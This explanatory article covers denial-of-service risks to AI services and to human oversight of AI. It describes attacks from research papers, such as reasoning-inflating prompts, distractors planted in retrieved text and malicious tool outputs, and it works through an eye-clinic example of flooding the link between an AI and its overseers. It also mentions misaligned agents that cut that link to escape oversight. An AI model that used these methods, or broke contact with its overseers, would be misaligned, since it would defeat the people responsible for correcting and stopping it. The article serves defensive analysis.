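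Part of that rise probably comes from how Ookla set its baseline. It counted a day as serious if a service received more than ten times its median daily number of complaints over the whole 471 days. According to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, Claude had hardly any complaints until mid-July 2025. That keeps its median low, and as more people used Claude, a smaller share of them had to complain to pass the threshold. The same article says that Claude's disruptions clustered around surges in demand and releases of new models. A defender at such a company therefore has to distinguish an attack from normal traffic that may double in a few weeks.

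### Why some prompts cost so much more than others

A language model handles text in tokens, short pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. (These are unrelated to the tokens in a token bucket.) The model first reads the whole prompt, then writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another run through the model. The cost of an answer therefore depends on how much text the model reads and writes. Written tokens usually cost several times as much as read ones, because the model can process many prompt tokens at once.

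Long texts also take up memory. While processing a request, the server stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, these results take up about 330 kilobytes per token at the usual precision. A 500-token request therefore needs 0.16 gigabytes, and a 30,000-token request needs almost 10 gigabytes.

Suppose a service limits each customer to 60 requests a minute and has 300 gigabytes of memory free for requests in progress. The price of $5 per million tokens is invented and, for simplicity, the same for reading and writing.

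| | 500 tokens per request | 30,000 tokens per request |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 60 | 60 |
| Tokens per minute | 30,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Cost per minute | $0.15 | $9 |
| Requests that fit in memory at once | about 1,800 | 30 |

Both customers are exactly at the limit, although one uses 60 times as much computing as the other. The elaborate searches at Chapel Hill caused the same problem on a smaller scale, but the staff there could count the facets before running the search. The length of a prompt is just as easy to count, but the length of the answer isn't known until the model has finished. Reasoning models make the amount of computing even harder to predict, because they write out long working before they answer, much of which the user never sees. A ten-word question can lead to 20,000 tokens of working.

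### Inputs that make a model do excess work

Researchers began looking for such inputs before chatbots became popular. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) used automated search to find inputs that maximised the energy or time a neural network needed. On language models, these inputs often increased both about 30-fold. The effect on image models was much weaker, because an image classifier does a similar amount of work for every picture, whereas text can break into more tokens or lead to a longer output. On Microsoft's commercial translation service, the inputs raised the response time from one millisecond to six seconds.

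They proposed measuring how much energy normal inputs use and stopping any run that uses far more. This works when legitimate inputs are similar, such as short sentences for translation. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which may have to answer a greeting and then analyse a novel.

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, studied attackers who never contact the model. Many AI services fetch web pages to answer questions, so the researchers placed distracting reasoning problems in the kind of text a model would retrieve, then asked ordinary questions about it. The models still answered correctly but also worked on the distractions, using up to 18 times as much reasoning as normal on one set of questions and up to 46 times as much on another. The models included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, both long since superseded.

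The multiples are so high partly because the original questions were easy. If a simple factual question normally takes 500 tokens of reasoning, 46 times that is 23,000, which a hard mathematics problem might also take. A more troubling problem is that the extra tokens count against the person who asked the question, so a limit on each user would restrict the victim. Methods for identifying clients don't help either, because the client is legitimate. Kumar and colleagues implemented several defences, one of which uses another model to remove irrelevant text before the reasoning model reads it. That adds a model run to every query, and the filter may discard something the user needed.

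*ReasoningBomb* (2026) considers attackers who send prompts themselves. The researchers trained a model to write short, natural-sounding prompts that make reasoning models reason at length. These prompts produced about 19,000 reasoning tokens on average, six to seven times as many as ordinary queries, and nearly 290 output tokens for each input token. That ratio is comparable to the amplification in some reflection attacks, but the extra load falls on the server's processors instead of a network link. Over 98% of the attacks got past each detector tested, whether it inspected the prompt, the output or both. Such attacks may be hard to detect because legitimate hard questions also often need long reasoning.

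Attackers can also run up costs through the outside tools that AI agents call, such as a search service or a calendar, because agents read what the tools return. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) found that a malicious tool could draw agents into long series of unnecessary calls by changing only the text it returned, while the final result stayed correct. Some tasks grew to more than 60,000 tokens, and the cost rose by a factor of up to 658. Other requests on the same hardware ran at about half their normal speed. Limiting the length of each answer didn't prevent this because no single answer was especially long.

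These are laboratory results, and neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek reported that costly prompts played a part in its outage. An attacker with a botnet may not need such prompts. They are more useful to someone who has few accounts or wants to run up a particular company's bill.

### Budgets in tokens

The obvious fix is to limit tokens instead of requests. A service can use the same token bucket as before but deduct the amount of text in each request, so a 30,000-token prompt uses 60 times as much of the allowance as a 500-token one.

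Token limits are hard to apply because the service doesn't know in advance how long an answer will be. Suppose a customer may use 100,000 tokens a minute and sends prompts of 2,000 tokens, with answers of up to 32,000. If the service reserves the maximum, it sets aside 34,000 tokens for each request and can admit only two at once. If the answers are only 500 tokens long, those two requests use just 5% of the budget. The service can return the unused tokens afterwards, but by then it has turned away requests it could have served.

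If the service instead deducts tokens after each answer, an attacker can start 100 requests at once, before it has deducted anything, and use up to 3.4 million tokens. Rapid Reset exploited much the same gap, because servers counted open streams and not unfinished work. Limiting simultaneous requests closes most of the gap.

Honest users with long tasks are the first to hit token budgets. A 200-page contract with 500 words per page is about 133,000 tokens. If a user's bucket holds at most 100,000, a lawyer can't submit the whole contract in one request, even after waiting for the bucket to refill.

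Agents have a less obvious problem, because at each step they usually read everything that has happened so far. Take a programming agent that works through 50 steps in half an hour, and whose record grows by 2,000 tokens per step. At step *k* it reads 2,000*k* tokens, so over the whole task it reads

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens

even though the final record is only 100,000 tokens long. With the budget of 100,000 tokens a minute, the agent stays within its limit for the first 30 steps and exceeds it after that. If it waits whenever the service refuses a request, it finishes about four minutes late. If its program treats a refusal as a fatal error, it loses 18 minutes of work. Many services charge less for text that the model has read before, and they can deduct less from the budget for it too.

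*Input threats*, a guide from the security non-profit OWASP, recommends limits for each user, plus a limit for all users together because an attacker may have many accounts. For agents, it adds caps on tool calls and cumulative limits over a whole chain of actions. A cumulative limit would eventually stop the attack in *Beyond Max Tokens*, but it would also stop an agent whose legitimate task turned out to be longer than expected.

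OWASP acknowledges that lower limits make a service less pleasant to use and advises operators to base them on actual usage data. It also allows exceptions where a refusal could be dangerous, as in emergency dispatch or medical triage.

### Spending caps

A spending cap cuts off an account once its bill reaches a set amount. Suppose a small shop has a chatbot on its website that anyone can use, pays an AI company for each token, and caps its bill at $500 a month. An attacker who sends 60 prompts a minute, each 30,000 tokens long, adds $9 a minute to the bill and reaches the cap in 56 minutes. The shop's customers then have no chatbot for the rest of the month.

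The cap saves the shop from a bill of nearly $13,000 a day, but it also gives the attacker an easy way to take the chatbot offline. The attacker would use up a cap of $25 a day in under three minutes, but the chatbot would be back the next morning. The shop would do better to reject long messages before they reach the model, since customers asking about delivery times rarely need to write 20,000 words. That rule wouldn't work for a law firm or a publisher, whose users may need to submit long documents.

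### Admission control and queues

Admission control means deciding whether to accept a request before starting work on it. The server estimates how much memory and computing the request will need, and refuses or queues it if there isn't enough free. This protects the requests already in progress, much as the Go web server's limit on unfinished work does. DeepSeek's closed registration was a cruder version that admitted or refused people regardless of what they wanted to ask.

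A server that admits any request that fits in its free memory favours short requests. When memory is nearly full, there is often room for a 500-token question but rarely for a 30,000-token document. The person who sent the document may wait indefinitely while hundreds of later requests go ahead, unless the server reserves memory for it as space becomes free.

The order in which a server runs queued jobs also affects how long they wait. Suppose a machine that does one job at a time has one 60-second job and five two-second jobs in its queue. If the long job goes first, the six jobs wait 53 seconds on average. If the short jobs go first, the average is five seconds, and the long job waits only ten. Real servers work on many requests at once, but the same effect appears whenever they are full.

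Putting short jobs first is therefore attractive, but an attacker can keep long jobs from ever starting by sending a steady stream of questions that take little compute to answer. The usual remedy is to raise a job's priority the longer it waits. This guarantees that every long job eventually runs, including an attacker's.

Services can also give priority to paying customers or to accounts with a long record of normal use. This is probably the most effective of these measures against someone with thousands of new accounts, because attackers have to spend money or time before they can do much damage. But it also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, including students and researchers who can't pay and have one long job to run.

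### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare cut off access to ChatGPT, the social network X and many other services it protected. The main disruption lasted about three hours. It at first resembled an attack by the Aisuru botnet, and engineers investigated that possibility before they found the internal cause, according to IDM's *DDoS attack surge threatens critical infrastructure*.

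Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, described the cause the same day in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. The company's bot detector scores each request using a file that lists the features to consider. Cloudflare produces a new file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network so that the detector can keep up with attackers. That morning, engineers changed the permissions in a database, which caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate rows. The file grew beyond a limit in the software that reads it, and the software crashed. That software was part of the proxy that handles customers' traffic, so visitors got error pages.

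The fault looked like an attack partly because it came and went. Engineers were updating the database one part at a time, so whether a new file was good or bad depended on which part had answered the query. The network recovered and failed again every few minutes until every part produced bad files. Cloudflare's public status page, which ran on other companies' systems, also went down by coincidence. This made some engineers suspect that someone was attacking both the network and the page.

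Some customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which did not crash but gave every request a score of zero, the score for a visitor that is almost certainly a bot. Sites that used the score to block bots therefore also blocked people, while other sites were unaffected.

The outage also affected Turnstile, the browser check that Chapel Hill's library had adopted. Cloudflare used Turnstile on its own login page, so most customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach the controls for routing their traffic around Cloudflare.

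The speed that makes Cloudflare's defences effective against a 45-second flood also spread the bad file around the world within minutes. Prince promised to check internally produced files as strictly as data from customers, and to add more switches that turn a feature off everywhere at once. A proxy could also let requests through without a score when the bot detector fails. On an ordinary day, most sites would prefer that to an outage, but an attacker who found a way to crash the detector could then send bots past it.

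## The network between an AI system and its human overseers: a clinic example

If an attacker floods the network between an AI system and the people who oversee it, the AI may keep running while nobody can see what it is doing or stop it. Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system while it runs and can correct or stop it. Overseers in another room or city can do this only while their connection works.

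Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and several research partners, examine this risk in the paper that describes the three-step defence. The first version, from 2025, listed ways to attack oversight, from DDoS floods to bribery. It singled out cloud-based AI systems, where an attacker can cut off the overseers while the AI keeps producing wrong results. A later revision reorganised the list as a threat model, which systematically describes a system's parts and how someone could attack them.

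### What overseers need

The model has six parts. Users give the AI system data and receive its results. Overseers watch the AI system, partly through separate oversight software that processes and displays its output. A superior supervises the overseers, and an external advisory board can issue guidelines. An attacker might read, change or interrupt any of the data flows between these parts.

Ditz and colleagues check the model against STRIDE, a 1999 list of six kinds of threat. In their analysis, one of the six, denial of service, affects the AI system and the oversight software. It threatens three things that oversight depends on: availability, meaning the systems work when someone needs them; epistemic access, meaning overseers can understand what the AI is doing; and causal power, meaning they can intervene.

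Epistemic access and causal power come from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which asks when oversight actually reduces risk. The answer is that the overseer has to meet four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, but for an AI that recommends university applicants it may be enough that the overseer can ignore the recommendation.
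- **Epistemic access.** The overseer has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation", including what state the system is in and what each possible intervention would do.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can choose an action and carry it out, which an exhausted or very bored person may fail to do.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk.

A flood of traffic mostly doesn't affect the last two. But a doctor who sees a wrong diagnosis and can't overrule it can only watch, and if her screen is frozen, she doesn't know when to press the stop button, even if it works.

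Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button. During a flood, the stop button in the oversight software becomes a pseudo-option, because it still looks normal on the screen but its command never reaches the AI system. The software could at least show the time of the last contact and mark the button as out of order.

An attack can also do harm by slowing the connection. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers lose causal power if they have only a split second to overrule a result. Suppose a doctor has 60 seconds to overrule a result before a technician acts on it. If a flood makes the scan take 50 seconds to load, the doctor has only 10 seconds left to read it.

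Sterz and colleagues also argue that a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. A doctor cut off by an attack is therefore not responsible for what the AI does in the meantime, but someone else may be, such as the manager who decided that the AI should keep running in that situation. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading this as a legal definition.

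### The eye clinic

Ditz and colleagues illustrate their model with a clinic that uses AI to read retinal scans. The scans are made with optical coherence tomography, which uses light to produce cross-sectional images of the retina. The AI suggests a diagnosis, such as diabetic retinopathy or age-related macular degeneration, and a treatment. Doctors decide whether to follow the suggestions, so they are both the AI's users and its overseers. This creates a conflict of interest, because a doctor who reports an AI error may also have to admit acting on it.

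The table lists the main data flows in the example, with a rough judgement of what would happen to each if the clinic's whole network failed.

| Information | Route | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms and medical history | Patient to doctor, in conversation | Still available |
| Scans, diagnosis and suggested treatment | AI system to doctor's workstation | Cut off |
| Requests for more or different images | Doctor's workstation to AI system | Cut off |
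| Highlighted regions, explanations and statistics | Oversight software to doctor | Cut off |
| Reports and instructions | Between doctor and chief physician | By phone or on paper |

The oversight software most likely runs on the clinic's own computers, so an attack that disables those computers disables the software too. The scanner can work on its own. Ditz and colleagues conclude that staff could still carry out emergency examinations, but without effective oversight.

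That conclusion seems right for a doctor who works remotely, but too strong for one in the building. A doctor who walks over to the scanner can look at the images on its screen, question the patient and ignore the AI's suggestion. By Sterz and colleagues' standard, this gives the doctor enough causal power over a system that only gives advice. The doctor would have less epistemic access than usual, without the explanations and perhaps without earlier scans to compare. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so the oversight is probably weakened rather than absent.

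The origin of the flood also matters. In the example, staff can reach the clinic's network from outside through a VPN, an encrypted connection over the internet. A flood from the internet would fill the clinic's incoming link and cut off doctors at home. It need not affect a workstation and a scanner that exchange data inside the building, unless that data passes through the same overloaded firewall. To cut off the doctors inside, an attacker would need ransomware, hijacked devices on the internal network, or brief unsupervised access to the network cable. Such access is plausible, since Ditz and colleagues note that hospitals often leave patients alone in consulting rooms.

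### Monitoring the connection and recognising the doctors

Ditz and colleagues cover the three steps for defending against DoS attacks in a single paragraph and add intrusion detection as a further countermeasure. They tested none of these defences. They describe their list of defences as a minimal set and leave others to estimate how easy each attack would be and how much damage it would do. The wider field is also unsettled. *Keeping an eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include some of the same researchers, finds that "oversight architectures are not well defined". Applying the three steps to a clinic therefore requires borrowing from defences developed for websites.

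The clinic should monitor the oversight connection as well as total traffic. Useful signs include how long a scan takes to reach the doctor, whether the AI system confirms commands, and how many VPN logins fail. A baseline is easier to set here than for a public website. Forty failed logins in a minute would be normal for a bank but suspicious for a clinic where a dozen doctors work known shifts.

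The alarm has to reach someone by another route, such as a phone call, because a message sent over the flooded network may not arrive. During the Cloudflare outage of November 2025, many customers similarly could not reach the controls they needed.

In the second step, the clinic needs to know whether a client is one of its doctors' devices or one of its own machines, not whether it is human. It can give each device and machine a cryptographic key and keep an allowlist of those keys. If 12 doctors each have a workstation and a laptop, the list has 24 entries for them, plus a few for the scanner and the monitoring programs.

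A test for humans would do much worse. At the pass rates Searles and colleagues give for reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles, 85,000 machines in a botnet of 100,000 would get in on their first attempt, and two of the 12 doctors would fail theirs. The test would also block wanted bots, because much of the traffic that oversight depends on comes from machines with no human present to solve a puzzle. Examples include a scanner sending images and a program checking that the AI still responds.

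An allowlist is practical here because the clinic knows its overseers in advance. The typical false positive is an on-call doctor who is blocked when using a new device because their laptop has just broken. The clinic therefore needs a quick way to admit new devices, for instance after a call to a colleague who recognises the doctor's voice. The revised paper also recommends an allowlist, but for USB sticks and other hardware that people plug into the clinic's machines. Ditz and colleagues warn that too strict a list can make the system unusable, which also applies to a list of doctors.

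In the paper's example of spoofing, an attacker gets a doctor's VPN login by sending an email that seems to come from the clinic's IT support. A key stored in the laptop's hardware is harder to steal this way than a password, but malicious software on the laptop could still use it. The clinic should therefore limit how much each listed device can do, for example to 20 scans a minute. It should exempt the stop command, because stopping a system that has already stopped changes nothing, and a limit might block a stop that is needed. Someone at the clinic should have to confirm any restart of the AI.

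### Filtering upstream and a second connection

The third step is to drop or slow all traffic that doesn't come from a listed device. The clinic's firewall can do this as long as the flood fits through the incoming link. Most of the network-layer attacks Cloudflare counts wouldn't fill a gigabit link, but a 100-megabit link would fill much sooner.

The internet provider has to filter a larger flood. It can't check the clinic's keys, but it can block all packets except those from a short list of addresses. Doctors at home often have addresses that change, so they would first connect to a relay with a fixed address on that list. Attackers might flood the relay instead, so it should sit in a network with much more capacity than the clinic's.

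A separate channel, such as a mobile data connection or a private line that carries only oversight traffic, avoids the full link. It doesn't need much capacity, since a stop command fits in one packet. A 50-megabyte scan takes 20 seconds to send over a 20-megabit-per-second mobile connection, which is slow but usable for the few cases that can't wait. The cheapest second channel is a telephone call to someone standing next to the scanner, provided the scanner has a physical stop button and the person knows when to use it.

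Two connections are independent only if they don't share a weak point, such as a cable under the street or a firewall. An unused backup can also fail unnoticed, so the clinic should regularly switch to it for an hour.

Ditz and colleagues recommend encrypting all communication between overseers and the AI, because an attacker who intercepted it could alter commands and send back false confirmations. The doctor would then believe that the AI had stopped when it was still running. Encryption doesn't prevent a flood of traffic, but it matters for the automatic contact check described below, because an attacker who could fake contact could defeat the check without restoring the real connection.

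### What the AI should do when it loses contact

Someone has to decide in advance whether the AI should stop or continue if these defenses fail and it loses contact with its overseers. If it stops, anyone who can flood the network can also halt care. If it continues, the same person can make it run unsupervised, which could help an attacker who has also found a way to corrupt the results. In another of the paper's examples, a patient corrupts them by wearing special contact lenses that make the AI misread the scan.

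Safety engineers have long faced the same choice with other machines, and the answer depends on which state does the least harm. Railway signals are designed to show red when their circuit fails, because a stationary train is usually safe. A drone that loses its radio link can't safely switch off its motors in the air, so many models fly back to where they took off. A ventilator has to keep running. Sterz and colleagues mention emergency procedures that put an AI system into such a fail-safe mode. The US standards institute NIST also asks that an AI system "can fail safely", according to text reproduced in the compliance guide The Art of Service.

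The eye clinic has an option between stopping and continuing, because the scanner is useful without the AI.

| When contact is lost | Effect on patients | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner and AI both stop | No examinations | Can close the eye clinic |
| Both continue as before | Normal service, but no doctor checks the AI | Can remove oversight |
| Scanner continues, AI gives no results | Staff take scans now, and doctors read them later | Can delay results |

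The last option seems best for routine examinations. It still harms someone with a detached retina, who may need treatment the same day, so the clinic also needs a doctor available for emergencies. Many AI systems have no equivalent of this option, because nothing useful still works once the AI stops. An AI that steers a vehicle, for example, has to stop it safely before handing over control.

A system that continues without oversight has another drawback if the AI might misbehave. Ditz and colleagues include misaligned AI agents, which pursue goals their operators didn't intend, among the threats in their revised model. Such an agent could gain freedom by breaking its connection to its overseers. It has no such reason to break the connection if losing contact makes it stop. This would matter for an agent that manages servers, but hardly for a program that only classifies images.

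### An example with a time limit

To detect lost contact, one machine commonly sends a short signal at regular intervals and the other answers. The timer that tracks missed signals has to run on the AI's side, because an overseer who has lost the connection can't tell the AI to stop. The following clinic and its numbers are invented to illustrate how this could work.

A town has five retinal scanners, which together examine 30 patients an hour. The AI marks each scan "urgent" or "routine", and a technician books the next appointment accordingly. An eye doctor in a city 40 kilometres away checks the results and can overrule them. Every ten seconds, the AI system sends a random number, and the doctor's software returns it with a signature, so nobody can answer with a recording of an earlier reply. If replies stop:

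1. For the first minute, nothing changes.
2. After one minute, the AI marks its results as unchecked, and a technician phones the doctor.
3. After 15 minutes, the AI stops giving results. The scanners continue to take and store images, and the technician sends anyone with sudden loss of sight to a hospital.
4. When contact returns, the doctor reviews the results from the gap before the AI resumes.

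With the 15-minute limit, the AI produces at most seven or eight unchecked results before it stops, and most floods would end before they interrupted the service. A one-minute limit would leave at most one unchecked result, but many brief floods and ordinary faults would then stop the AI.

If the timer reset as soon as contact returned, an attacker who knew the limit could flood the network for 14 minutes, pause for one, and start again. The AI would then run without oversight 93% of the time and never stop. The fourth rule can prevent this if the timer resets only after the doctor finishes the review. The doctor can't read seven scans in a one-minute pause, so the timer would reach 15 minutes during the next flood.

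A very short limit creates the opposite problem. If the AI stopped after one minute and each restart took ten minutes of checks, an attacker could use one-minute floods to keep it off for ten minutes in every eleven.

The signal can also give a false impression that oversight is working. If a flood makes half of all signals or their replies fail at random, six must fail in a row before a minute passes without contact, which takes 2⁷ − 2 = 126 signals, or 21 minutes, on average. A 50-megabyte scan consists of tens of thousands of packets and would hardly get through such a connection. The doctor would have lost epistemic access long before the AI noticed. A better check would have the doctor's software download a test image every minute and report whether it arrived in time. Even this would show only that the doctor's computer can receive scans, since the doctor may have left the room.

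After a two-hour outage, the doctor has 60 scans to read. At two minutes each, that takes another two hours, while new patients keep arriving.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and the eye clinic's AI is likely to be one. Ditz and colleagues attribute this to the sensitive health data it processes. The law firm Taylor Wessing instead points to the Act's coverage of AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, under existing EU product law.

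The European Commission's text of *Article 14* says that people must be able to oversee such systems effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to monitor a system's operation, interpret and override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". These requirements correspond closely to epistemic access and causal power. The article doesn't say what should happen when overseers lose contact, though a remote stop button that fails in every flood would be hard to reconcile with it. The manufacturer can build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the clinic to put in place, which could include a second connection.

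The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to faults in the system or its environment, which seem to include a failed hospital network. The article allows backup or fail-safe plans as part of the solution but doesn't require them.

It is less clear whether the article's cybersecurity rule covers a flood. The rule concerns outsiders who alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. A flood against the clinic's internet link may leave the AI's outputs unchanged and exploit only the link's limited capacity. The article names AI-specific attacks such as corrupted training data and misleading inputs, but not denial of service. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 more generally.

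None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers, including medical devices.

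The medical device industry had sought different treatment, but MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that industrial AI received an exemption in the same negotiations and medical devices did not. This could still change under a separate Commission proposal from December 2025, which would move medical devices to another part of Annex I (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Manufacturers of products in that part don't ultimately have to meet the AI Act's essential requirements, according to the International Bar Association. In September 2026, Trevino wrote in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that there was still time to influence the proposal.

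If medical devices keep their current place in the Act, the clinic will mainly have the duties of a "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system. The International Bar Association says these duties include informing staff about the requirements of human oversight. But if a system was already on the market before the start date, the new rules generally cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private clinic that buys an existing scanner in July 2028 could therefore use it for years without ever having these duties.

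## Floods of reports that exhaust human reviewers

Too many reports can overwhelm the people who oversee an AI system even when every server and connection works. Someone has to read each report and decide what to do about it, and reviewers have only so many hours a day. Software security teams and conference committees have the same problem. A flood of reports delays the genuine ones, much as a flood of traffic on a network link delays genuine requests.

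Suppose 30 reports arrive each hour and a team can review only 20. The queue grows by ten an hour, so after eight hours 80 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait four hours. The operator of an overloaded website can often rent more servers within minutes, but a new reviewer may need months of training.

Suppose only five of the 30 reports an hour are genuine. A filter that removes 90% of the junk and wrongly drops 2% of the genuine reports passes on 2.5 + 4.9 = 7.4 reports an hour, which the team can handle. It loses one genuine report in 50, or one every ten hours. Without the filter, the team can read only two thirds of what arrives, so if reports keep arriving at that rate, one genuine report in three goes unread.

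The filter is no longer enough if the junk rises from 25 reports an hour to more than 151, because more than 20 reports an hour then get through again. Someone who writes reports with an AI model can send six times as many for very little money.

Reviewing reports costs far more than sending them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a talk by the founder of the curl software project, quotes an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, reviewing them would take $128,000 of engineers' time, about 400 times the cost of the scan, though a real team would probably skim many of them. The 400-fold ratio is not far below the 557-fold traffic amplification that attackers once got from time servers.

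### Worthless reports at curl

curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. From 2019, curl ran a bug bounty, which pays people who report genuine security flaws. It paid over $90,000 for 81 of them. Reports came in through HackerOne, a website that handles them for many companies and projects.

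By July 2025, about 20% of that year's reports to curl's security team were what Stenberg calls "AI slop", and only about 5% had turned out to describe genuine vulnerabilities, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). About two reports arrived per week, though eight came in one week. Three or four of the team's seven members worked on each report, for between half an hour and three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours for every genuine vulnerability. Stenberg worked on curl full time, but some of his colleagues might have had only three hours a week for it.

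The worthless reports took so long to review because they looked plausible. One report in Stenberg's talk named a function that didn't exist and described a crash that never happened, with invented debugger output as proof. Someone had to check all this before the team could reject the report.

Removing the AI slop would not have solved the problem. If 20 of every 100 reports were slop and five were genuine, a perfect slop filter would have raised the genuine share from 5% to just over 6%. The other 75 included reports of ordinary bugs and poor reports that people had written, or seemed to have written, themselves.

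Stenberg tried to discourage slop anyway by making reporters state whether they had used AI and announcing instant bans for slop. In a post quoted by OSnews, he wrote, "We are effectively being DDoSed." According to LWN, people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting to AI use. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. HackerOne also lowers the reputation of users whose reports a project rejects, but a new account has no reputation to lose. Public shaming worked somewhat better, though not well enough.

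Some people suggested that curl charge reporters a fee and refund it for proper reports. Only bad reporters would have lost money, whereas proof of work requires computation from every visitor. Stenberg thought a fee was hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting it.

The curl project ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026 and moved reports to GitHub, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Stenberg had acknowledged months earlier that skilled researchers might lose interest without the money, while people who sincerely believed their AI-written reports were helpful might carry on.

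AI was already finding real flaws by then. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* cites Stenberg's count of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. AISLE, which sells an AI code analyser, says its product led to 24 changes to curl's code and found five confirmed vulnerabilities in the months before the bounty ended.

### Good reports in larger numbers

In March 2026, curl went back to HackerOne, without offering rewards, because GitHub had not worked well enough. The slop had almost disappeared. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, about three times the figure for early 2025. Ending the bounty may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because people from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were also getting more and better reports. Better AI tools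 probably account for much of the change.

Better reports did not reduce reviewers' work. The table applies the 2025 estimate of 1.5 to 12 hours per report to later reporting rates, which come from *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) and Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026.

| | Reports per week | Hours of review per week |
|---|---|---|
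| First half of 2025 | about 2 | 3–24 |
| September 2025 | 3–4 | 5–48 |
| May 2026 | more than 7 | more than 11–84 |
| October 2026, at its busiest | about 70 | 105–840 |

The later figures are probably too low, because a good report takes longer to handle than a bad one. The team has to understand the flaw, judge its severity, write a fix, work out which versions are affected and publish an explanation. Reports also arrive in bursts. On 14 May 2026, a public holiday in Sweden, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 18 May 2026 that this was as many as curl received in two months two years earlier. By then he was spending almost all his days on security reports, and his wife had expressed concern about his working hours for the first time.

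Throughout July 2026, curl accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts. This resembles an internet provider dropping all traffic to a machine under attack, except from a short allowlist of known clients. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) describes immediate relief among the maintainers, who went back to improving the software. One person sent a report by email, and Stenberg ignored it. No emergency came to light, but he acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether attackers had gained anything from the pause.

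The reports resumed in August, and by October the team was struggling again. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) sets out a policy that, since 26 October, has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, while high and critical ones stay private. Over 90% of earlier submissions had quickly turned out to be below high severity. The policy lets outsiders share the work on each report, though it doesn't reduce that work. It also lets attackers read about a flaw before users have the fix, so curl applies the policy only to less dangerous flaws.

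curl also reduced the number of proposed code changes that one contributor may have open at a time to two, whether or not the contributor uses AI. Like the Go web server's defence against Rapid Reset, this limits unfinished work. A contributor who sends good changes can send another as soon as the maintainers have dealt with one.

### Five papers and a video at STOC 2027

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The 99-member committee has about 17 papers per member, and several people normally read each paper.

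Under the new rules, the organisers limit how much each person can submit, and they test whether authors understand their own papers. They don't try to separate AI-written papers from the rest. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but authors must disclose any substantial use.

| Rule | Similar defence against DDoS attacks | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At most five papers per author | Rate limit | 333 authors working alone could still send 1,665 papers |
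| Named human authors | Identifying the sender | Reviewers may favour well-known names |
| A video in which an author explains the paper | Challenge | Takes honest authors' time and favours good speakers |

Authors must also post their papers publicly, which discourages them from submitting unfinished drafts to meet the deadline. Because the papers are public, reviewers can give them to an AI model without breaking confidentiality.

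The most interesting of these rules is the video, which should last 20 to 30 minutes. Unlike a CAPTCHA, which a bot's operator can automate, the video requires an author to appear in person and explain each paper. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. The committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

Reviewers aren't required to watch all 1,665 videos, which would take about 700 hours. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This saves time, but reviewers could reject a correct and important proof because the speaker was nervous. Authors can ask the committee chair for an exception to any rule.

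The limit of five papers doesn't stop a newcomer from sending a single AI-written paper. The machine-learning conference ICLR is stricter with newcomers. For 2027 it allows most authors 20 papers each, but only one for people who have never published at a major conference in the field. Its organisers say these policies "rate-limit" submissions. Like AI services that favour older accounts, they also put honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

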